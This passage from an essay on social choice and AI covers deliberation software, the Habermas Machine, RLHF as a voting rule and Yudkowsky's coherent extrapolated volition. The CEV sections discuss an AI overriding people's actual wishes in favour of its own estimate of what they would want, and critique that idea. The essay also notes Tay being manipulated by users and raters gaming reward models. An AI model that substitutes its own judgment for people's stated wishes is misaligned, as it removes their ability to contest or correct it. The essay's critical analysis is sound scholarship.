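A larger difficulty is that most of the public doesn't take part in the discussion. A random sample can show what people would think after a weekend of study, but everyone else still holds the opinions they had before. If the two groups favour different options, as the changes of winner suggest they often would, a government has to choose between what the public wants and what it would probably want if it knew more. Calling the second the popular will requires a justification beyond the sample's results.

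One response is to involve more people in many small discussions. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) analyses a procedure in which randomly chosen groups each discuss two options and pick one. The option that wins the most pairwise contests becomes the collective choice. In one version of the model, a group takes account of how strongly its members feel, so two people who slightly prefer a pool would give way to one who badly needs a library. This assumes that people can convey the strength of their preferences and don't exaggerate. Sahrani also proved that, under various conditions, people in a discussion can gain by stating a false opinion.

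Discussion also doesn't remove the need for a voting rule. In *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023) proved an impossibility theorem about rules meant to work alongside deliberation, and concluded that each way of avoiding it compromises a core democratic value.

### Software that looks for agreement

Since the 2010s, developers have built tools that let far more people take part than a weekend meeting can hold. The tools replace most of the talking with written statements, and each tool needs a way to choose among the statements.

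| Tool | Who writes the statements | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | Participants | Approval across groups that the software identifies |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, with researchers editing | Polis scores and the researchers' selection |
| Habermas Machine | A language model | A simulated vote, then a real one |
| Generative social choice | A language model | A procedure that represents one bloc at a time |

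Polis is an online platform that activists and officials in Taiwan used in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which discourages quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports, roughly by multiplying the groups' approval rates.

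Suppose the software finds a group of 900 people and another of 100. One statement has the support of 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one. Another has 70 percent support in both. The first has more supporters, 865 to 700, but its score is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, compared with 0.49 for the second. The score is designed to reward broad support over majority support, but it also makes the result depend on how the software draws the groups. If the software had treated all 1,000 people as one group, the first statement would have won.

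In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for an AI system. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, selected those with support across the groups Polis had found, merged similar ones and rewrote the results as instructions. They then trained a language model to follow this "constitution". Only about half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The public had real influence over the rules, but the average participant voted on only about 34 statements, and nobody voted on the finished document as a whole. Separate votes on connected propositions can produce a combination that almost nobody chose, and here the researchers had to prevent contradictions through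 their editing.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind went further and had a language model write the statements. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described their system in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public discussion. It works with small groups in the following steps:

- Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question.
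- A language model uses these opinions to draft 16 possible group statements.
- A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks one. The system does this four times.
- The participants rank the four winning drafts, and a real election picks one.
- The participants criticise the winner, the model drafts revised statements, and they vote again.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together during the process. Tessler and colleagues also found that the winning statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's.

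Participants see only 4 of the first 64 drafts, because predicted votes eliminate the rest. Both elections use Markus Schulze's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares chains of majorities. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that this rule is a poor way to find common ground, because it readily sacrifices a minority to please a slight majority. Suppose a model produces 99 bland summaries and one that insults a minority. If a bare majority prefers the insulting summary to each of the others, it wins. Tessler and colleagues' finding about minority opinions is an average over their experiments, so it doesn't rule this out for a particular group.

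Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30 percent of participants all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to a particular one, that statement is vetoed. Some statement always survives, at least if the rule is relaxed slightly, because participants can take turns striking out equal shares of the statements until only a few are left, and no group has the right to veto those. In the example, the insulted minority makes up almost half the participants and prefers 99 percent of the statements to the insult, so it can easily block the insult.

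The size of the veto depends on which statements count as possible, and the language model determines that. If 30 percent of a group prefers 75 percent of the model's output to a given statement, they can block it. If a developer adjusts the model so that these participants prefer only 65 percent of its output to the statement, they lose the veto, even though no participant has changed their mind. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. This is a demanding condition in politics, where people already argue about whether language models are biased.

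Other critics question whether such a machine should aim for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another. The objection has some force, since the participants communicate through the machine instead of directly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that the machine could instead produce a clear account of where a group agrees and disagrees, which people could use as an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. If they voted, they would again have to choose a voting rule.

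### Representing people who don't agree

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure that summarises a population's opinions in a short list of statements rather than a single one, with a mathematical guarantee that the list is proportional. The procedure relies on a language model to predict how well a statement would represent a given person and to write a statement that would represent many people well.

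Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The procedure finds the statement that best represents some group of 20, measured by how satisfied the group's least satisfied member is with it. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, then repeats the search among those remaining until everyone has a statement.

If some possible statement would represent 20 people at a given level, say "excellently", the procedure guarantees that the list represents at least one of them at least that well. Consider the first of those 20 to be assigned a statement. All 20 were still available at that point, so the procedure could have chosen their shared statement. It must have chosen one that represented everyone in its bloc at least as well, and that bloc includes this person. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those on a ballot, which partly answers the earlier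 worry about options that nobody votes on. But it ensures only that at least one of the 20 is well represented, and it assumes that the language model performs both tasks perfectly.

Fish and colleagues tested the method on American opinions about abortion. They produced five statements from the views of 100 people, then asked another 100 how well the statement assigned to them captured their view. Of these, 84 answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". *Generative Social Choice* (2025) turned the method into a more practical system called PROSE, which needs only some text about each person and the desired length of the list of statements. Writing good statements is the harder task for the model, so PROSE generates many candidates before choosing.

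A good summary of disagreement is useful, but if it contains five statements about abortion that call for incompatible laws, legislators would still need an aggregation rule to choose one of those laws. The proportional guarantee doesn't determine which law they should choose.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that software can combine thousands of opinions, but people using these tools still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them, an idea close to Hidalgo's software agents. This would save time, but citizens would miss the learning that seems to have mattered most in the deliberative polls, where preferences became most orderly among the participants who ended up knowing the most. If a good argument changes a representative's position, the citizen, who hasn't heard the argument, may still disagree.

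## What voting rule is at work when an AI is trained on people's preferences?

AI companies use people's preferences to shape how a language model answers every question, including those no group has met to discuss. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly on it. RLHF has to combine the views of many raters, so it contains an aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that this is true even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine those views.

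### From comparisons to answers

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard process. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, and raters see two at a time and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each possible answer a single score r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula:

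chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. The developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. They then adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

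The formula treats disagreement among raters as random error around one set of scores. That may be reasonable when they are checking arithmetic. But when they disagree because their values differ, giving each answer a single score means settling that disagreement somehow.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose raters compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the reward model can give each answer any score. The best-fitting scores then rank the answers by Borda count. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the key equation in 1929, in a paper on tournaments, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

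Raising B's score slightly makes the comparisons it won more probable and the ones it lost less probable. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the net improvement in fit is proportional to B's actual wins minus the wins that the scores predict. At the best fit, no change helps, so every answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins depend only on an answer's own score and the scores it competes against. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win, every answer competes against the same scores, so a higher score always means more predicted wins. An answer with more actual wins, which are its Borda points, must therefore have a higher score.

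In the earlier example with five voters, three rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. If the voters are raters and the options are answers, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share that the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The scores mispredict the win rate for every pair, but each answer's total is the same in both columns, with A's two win rates adding up to 120 percent and B's to 140 percent. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have the higher score, but adding C makes B the winner. RLHF therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does. In RLHF, the alternatives are whatever answers the developers happened to collect.

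Further training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results, where k measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, B would become about 1.4 times as common as A with k = 1 and about 21 times as common with k = 10, even though three of the five raters prefer A.

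According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the scores. This apparent data cleaning replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The winner changes to A, because A beats both B and C by 3 to 2.

The right rule depends partly on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who apply the designers' own standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide on behalf of the public. If they provide evidence, there is a case for the Borda count, because Young found that it picks the option most likely to be best when voters are barely better than chance. If they have authority, the three who prefer A can reasonably complain. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and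 handling each according to the raters' role. For example, designers might treat ratings of accuracy as evidence and ratings of offensiveness as decisions.

### Near-duplicate answers

In the five-rater example, C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone ranks C just below B, and adding C to the list puts B ahead of A.

Adding copies of A can reverse this. Suppose the sample contains four differently worded but equally good versions of A, and raters choose between them at random. Each version wins 50 percent of its comparisons with the other three and 60 percent against B and C, for an average of 54 percent. B wins 40 percent against each version of A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 52 percent. A is ahead again, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

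Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of versions in a sample is weak evidence of what people prefer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding near-duplicates can substantially change the scores that standard RLHF learns. The paper's fix weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. The four versions of A would then share roughly the weight of one answer, and B would lead as before. This guarantee is also a theorem, and it depends on how developers measure the distance between answers. A measure based on wording would treat two answers that differ only by the word "not" as near-duplicates, even though they have opposite meanings.

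The choice of comparisons also affects rankings of AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, uses the same formula for its leaderboard. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, warn that the rankings are highly sensitive to which models the site pairs, and that it pairs new and highly ranked models more often than others.

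### Scoring an answer above one that everyone prefers

The Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers. Real reward models don't follow it exactly, because they also have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they compute scores from features of each answer. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with such scores, the usual fitting methods can rate an answer above one that every rater prefers. The scores can also contradict the majority's ranking, even when the majority's preferences are consistent and a weighted sum could have matched them.

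Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the cause in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using a case with only one rater. The table adds numbers to their case, for a rater who cares twice as much about politeness as about thoroughness.

| Answer | Thoroughness | Politeness | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

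The rater prefers A to C and C to B. A differs greatly from the other answers in thoroughness, while B and C barely differ in anything. If the squares of the reward model's weights on thoroughness and politeness must add up to 1, the best fit therefore puts a weight of about 0.998 on thoroughness and 0.055 on politeness. B then scores higher than C, even though the rater prefers C.

If there were only one rater, a developer could solve the problem by removing the limit, but disagreement among several raters creates a similar limit. If raters split 60 to 40 over two answers, a large difference in scores would make the choices of the 40 percent extremely improbable, so the best fit keeps the difference small. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different answers then have the most influence on the weights, and the fitted scores can contradict a unanimous preference between two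 similar answers.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur when the scores come from polynomials of any fixed degree, or from small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights. Taking majority verdicts first doesn't help either. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are weighted sums, any rule that uses only those verdicts can fail in the same way.

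These theorems show that bad cases exist, not that they are common, and a large group of raters will rarely be unanimous. The problem may matter more when developers train a model on written principles, such as those the public helped to draft for Anthropic. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If the voters are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they could easily be unanimous, and a reward model could still give a higher score to an answer that is worse on all three.

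Researchers have proposed several fixes. Ge and colleagues' rule builds the ranking from the top in Copeland order, placing an answer only where a weighted sum can put it without overriding a unanimous preference. The rule respects unanimity and consistent majorities if a weighted sum can represent each rater's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy would instead change the data. They proved that weighted sums respect unanimity when the comparisons evenly cover all kinds of difference between answers and every difference is the same size. This setting is idealised, and majority preferences can still lose in it.

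In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) let each answer's score differ slightly from the weighted sum during fitting. They also add a penalty whenever the weighted sum alone gets a unanimous or majority preference wrong. On one set of real people's preferences, their weights violated about 16 percent fewer such preferences than the standard fit. This gain is modest and applies to weighted sums, not to the large neural networks that companies train.

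### Mild and strong preferences

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. If one person repeated the same comparison many times, their consistency would suggest how strong the preference is, since people waver more when they care less. Developers usually pool single comparisons from many people, which hides this information.

To see how much this can matter, assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and are comparable between people. Assume also that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, where an option's score is five times that person's utility for it.

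| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 80% of people | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |

Overall, A wins about half its comparisons with B, although A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. If people value a hundred more answers exactly as they value B, every comparison is close to a coin toss. A rule that uses one comparison per person can then find A only by luck.

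Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average that the method achieves. It depends on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility, which they call β and which is 5 in the example. They proved that when each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

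(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. The Borda count, and therefore idealised RLHF, does worse than this, but its distortion is at most the square of that number, or about 6.4.

RLHF loses this protection when developers penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as they normally do. Suppose 97 percent of people value answers A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3 percent value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons that involve A or B are against C. A wins 3.2 percent of these and B wins 3.6 percent, because the small group strongly prefers B to C. B therefore gets a higher score than A. If the original model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps C rare, and training mainly makes B more likely relative to A, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19.

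Gölz and colleagues proved that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β. But their example requires the mix of answers that raters compare to be very different from the mix the original model produces. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match. Their bounds also describe worst cases in a mathematical model, so the typical loss could be far smaller.

Collecting more information from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater to make two comparisons instead of one, or to pick the best of three answers, can reveal how preferences are distributed if the population meets certain conditions. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

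### Training without a single score

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, estimates how often people would prefer one answer to another instead of giving each answer a single score. It then trains a language model against a rival, aiming for answers that people prefer at least half the time, whatever the rival does. For a single prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. This voting rule gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities beats it on average.

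When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so in the five-rater example it always picks A. In a cycle, it gives more than one answer a chance. If the cycle has three answers, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Among Condorcet's 60 voters judging crime policies, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. A therefore gets a probability of 24/40 (60 percent), B gets 10/40 (25 percent), and C gets 6/40 (15 percent).

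We can check this by calculating the lottery's average margin against a rival that always gives the same answer:

- Against A: 0.25 × (−6) + 0.15 × 10 = 0
- Against B: 0.60 × 6 + 0.15 × (−24) = 0
- Against C: 0.60 × (−10) + 0.25 × 24 = 0

A rival that mixes the three answers also only breaks even against the maximal lottery. The lottery picks A most often, yet the Borda count puts B first, with 69 points to A's 58 and C's 53, and Young's method ranked A last. So the most common answer in a maximal lottery isn't necessarily the best one, even though the lottery is hard to beat.

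Nash learning has a strong guarantee on utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee in their model, even with the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. Adding exact copies of an answer also doesn't change a maximal lottery, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) argues that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because it mixes answers. By the paper's theorem, however, it mixes them only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, a maximal lottery gives the majority's answer every time.

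A chatbot can serve minorities more directly because it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that fit separate reward models to different groups, show several answers at once, or adapt to the individual user. This works well for a choice that affects only the person asking, such as the style of a poem, but it can't settle which patient should get the only available kidney.

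### Do AI answers produce cycles?

No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because scoring A above B and B above C means scoring A above C. Liu and colleagues proved that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. They also proved that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

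A cycle is more likely in a large set of answers because more groups of answers could form one. With three raters and all rankings equally likely, any three answers have a 5.6 percent chance of forming a cycle. Three hundred answers can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is 0.944 to the power of 100, or about 0.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues assume that each rater draws a strict ranking independently of the others. All rankings can be equally likely, or they can follow a model in which each answer has a weight and a rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many answers there are. Under these assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also approaches zero as the number of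 answers grows, so the cycles aren't confined to bad answers.

But these theorems keep the number of raters fixed while the number of answers grows. In a very large population whose rankings follow the same model with unequal weights, a majority would prefer the answer with the greater weight in any pair, so there would be no cycles. As in the small online polls, many of the predicted cycles come from having few voters, so the result gives more reason to expect cycles in small panels of raters than in the public.

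The available data are more orderly than random rankings. *TASTE* (2026) studied designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs and measured how often majority preferences formed cycles on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced cycles 21.1 percent of the time. The observed rate was no higher than that on any criterion, but it was statistically significantly lower on only four, with 80 cases per criterion. Designers may also share more standards than people who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

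### Careless and strategic raters

All of these theorems take the raters' reported preferences as given. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers are closer to what Converse called non-attitudes. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but the inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so their errors wouldn't cancel out in a larger sample.

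*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants compared texts and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. Wu also trained reward models, with 86 million to 2 billion parameters, on deliberately corrupted labels. The reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, which suggests that the models can tolerate some careless labeling. But the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it could miss the damage.

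Raters may also have a reason to lie, because under idealised RLHF, as under the Borda count, they can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last. This incentive is weak for a paid rater who never uses the system, but it might be strong for a campaign group that volunteers ratings for a widely used chatbot.

According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They take a median of separately fitted models instead of pooling all the labels, so raters gain little by lying, much as with the median for the library budget. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that two other methods are fully strategy-proof when weighted sums of features can represent everyone's utilities. One method holds a separate vote on each choice the AI will face, and the other, random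 dictatorship, follows one rater drawn by lot. However, their AI always chooses between two options, and voters already have no reason to lie under majority rule in that case. A chatbot has far more than two possible answers to most questions, so the protection may not carry over. An and Du's review still lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

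## Could a machine work out what people would want on reflection?

Every procedure so far uses what people actually said, on a ballot, in a survey or after a weekend of discussion. But people often speak without knowing much about the question. Another approach is to estimate what they would want if they knew more and had thought harder, and to combine those wishes instead. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal programmers should give a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

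Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would extend this reasoning to every living person and every question. It would model each mind in detail and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. Becoming more the person they wish they were can remove desires as well as add them. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. On Yudkowsky's account, the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. The AI would also model people growing up together because they change one another's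 views, so a Fred who did all his thinking alone would be a poor guide to Fred's volition.

An extrapolation can go wrong in three ways, which Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means Fred might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle means his wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred today. He would agree at once about the boxes, but he might find some of his extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

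### What "coherent" requires

Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly object. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. If the AI simply adds up strengths, the smaller group wins only if its members care, on average, more than six times as much as members of the larger one. The AI would therefore have to compare how strongly different people feel, and the proposal doesn't explain how.

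Where wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, suggests that nearly everyone, on reflection, might want not to be turned into paperclips, but that they might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

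This caution avoids some contradictions by giving fewer answers. Suppose that, even after extrapolation, two thirds of people prefer future A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If two thirds counts as enough agreement, the AI has contradictory instructions. If it doesn't, the AI leaves things alone, which favours whatever is already happening. Better information might remove the cycle, but Arrow's theorem applies however well informed the rankings are.

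Yudkowsky meant the scheme only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated volition could replace. He was unsure of the details when he published it. He worried that people would be stuck with the programmers' first attempt if large changes needed too much agreement, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

### The trouble with perfect advisers

Moral philosophers had been arguing about a similar idea for decades. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you. Peter Railton gave a well-known version in *Facts and Values* (1986). The adviser has to want things for the actual person, because the two have different needs. A fully informed Ana wouldn't need a guidebook, but she would want the real Ana to have one.

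One objection is that "fully informed" has no single meaning. To compare two lives properly, the adviser presumably has to know what it is like to live each one. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person may be unable to know all this, since some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who has lived in a dozen cities can't find out what life is like for a contented villager who has never heard of anywhere else.

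The order of the experiences matters too. An adviser who samples luxury first may find a monastery bleak, while one who starts in the monastery may find luxury shallow. We could erase the adviser's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, but the adviser would then have conflicting verdicts and need some way to weigh them.

The four changes in Yudkowsky's proposal have the same problem. Suppose Carla wishes she were more devout, and a devout Carla would refuse to read critics of her faith. If the AI first makes her the person she wishes she were, she never takes the critics seriously and stays devout. If it first gives her all the critics' arguments, she may lose both her faith and her wish to be more devout. Neither order is neutral, and asking Carla to choose doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would still have to decide which version of her to ask.

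*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests extrapolating many versions of one person, from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a parliament. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on a single path. But the problems of social choice theory would then arise within one person. The versions might collectively rank three careers in a cycle, just as three voters can, and someone would have to decide how many seats each path gets.

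A reader's comment on the same essay defends Yudkowsky on the grounds that ideal-adviser theories are attempts to define what is good for a person, while his proposal is a method for finding out what to do. A method can be useful without being perfect, and he could treat Carla's two possible futures as spread, in which case the AI would not act. This reply is fair, but the AI would then give the least guidance on questions where different paths lead to different values, and those probably include many of the questions that people most want a government to settle.

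### Berlin's warning

Even a perfect estimate of what someone would want might be dangerous if a ruler used it. The classic warning comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. If people have a "real" self that is wiser than their everyday self, he argued, a ruler who claims to speak for it can "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and call the result freedom. Rousseau comes close to this when he says that an outvoted citizen learns he was mistaken about the general will.

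Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to force people to do something for their own good. He objected to the further claim that this isn't really force because they would have agreed if they had understood. Someone who makes that claim can deny that anyone refused, and so avoid having to justify overriding a refusal.

The best reply is probably Charles Taylor's in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). People can be wrong about what they want. A man may wreck a friendship out of spite and later recognise that the friendship mattered more to him. It doesn't follow that an official knows better than he does, and people differ so much that no official doctrine could reliably correct them. On this view, an estimate of someone's considered wishes is a reason to advise them, but the decision remains theirs.

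Yudkowsky agrees about human rulers. He says we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he exempts the AI. He thinks people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good", and that an AI need not share these faults. He also suggests a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either allow it or switch the AI off. He hoped that direct voting would take over once people's decisions matched their volitions.

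These safeguards leave citizens with little chance to object. Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. But if they can't see why the AI acted, they can't tell a good extrapolation from a bad one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes a related objection using Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them. On this view, a perfectly kind AI ruler would still dominate its citizens if they couldn't effectively contest what it did. Rost adds that people can judge an authority by its record only if they can assess that record, and they may not be able to when the ruler is far more capable than them.

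### Who counts?

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid imposing the programmers' values on everyone else. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they can't avoid it, because "the views of society" don't exist until someone has made three choices:

- Standing: whose views count.
- Measurement: how to find out what those views are.
- Aggregation: how to combine them.

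The AI can't make these choices by consulting society, because it must first know whom to consult and how. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in many countries depended on a vote among men.

His example is self-driving cars, whose energy use per mile can vary by 13 percent depending on their programming. Driving fast suits the passengers, but driving slowly is better for almost everyone else. A town of 1,000 people might have to choose a default speed by majority vote.

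| | Prefer fast | Prefer slow |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people who use the cars | 150 | 50 |
| 800 people who don't | 240 | 560 |
| Whole town | 390 | 610 |

If only the users count, the cars drive fast, by 150 votes to 50. If everyone counts, they drive slowly, by 610 to 390, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the voting rule is the same. A vote on who should count doesn't settle the question. If people vote for whichever electorate gives them the speed they want, the users will choose to exclude everyone else and the whole town will choose to include everyone.

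How to measure people's preferences is just as unsettled. A car would infer one preference from observing a fast-driving environmentalist and another from asking her how she ought to drive. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6 percent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Some of that range reflects what researchers asked about, but much of it seems to come from how they asked.

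Idealising people's views is another way of measuring them, and Baum doubts that it always improves the views. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't start out wanting this. A defender of idealisation could answer that Baum is judging the conclusion by his own unreflective views. But preferring the considered view to the common-sense one is a moral choice, so this answer supports Baum's main point.

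Yudkowsky partly answers the question of whose wishes should count. He asks what advice an atheist American programmer should give to terrorists who were building such an AI, and what advice they would give him. Neither could persuade the other to include only their own side, so each would say to include everyone. This is a good argument for counting all living people, because it appeals even to enemies. It is a weaker argument for counting animals or children not yet born, who can't bargain for themselves. It also doesn't protect minorities once everyone is included. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refused to write in a bill of rights to stop them, because he thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

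People can also exploit each of the three choices. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to do this. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders can manipulate the system after it is built. In the most extreme case, someone kills everyone who disagrees with them, and an AI that follows the values of the living then finds a consensus. A milder case occurred in 2016, when Twitter users quickly taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it, to be obscene. If AI systems themselves had standing, their owners could gain votes by copying them.

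A rule that is strategy-proof in the usual sense keeps voters from gaining by misreporting their own preferences. It doesn't protect against these methods, which change whose preferences reach the system or what those people want.

### Models that stand in for citizens

Nobody can yet extrapolate a person as Yudkowsky imagined, but researchers have used language models to predict what particular people will say. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues gave a model extensive survey data about each person in a large group of Americans and had it answer new questions as that person. They compared the answers of these "twins" with those of the real people in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins'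 answers also varied less than the people's did.

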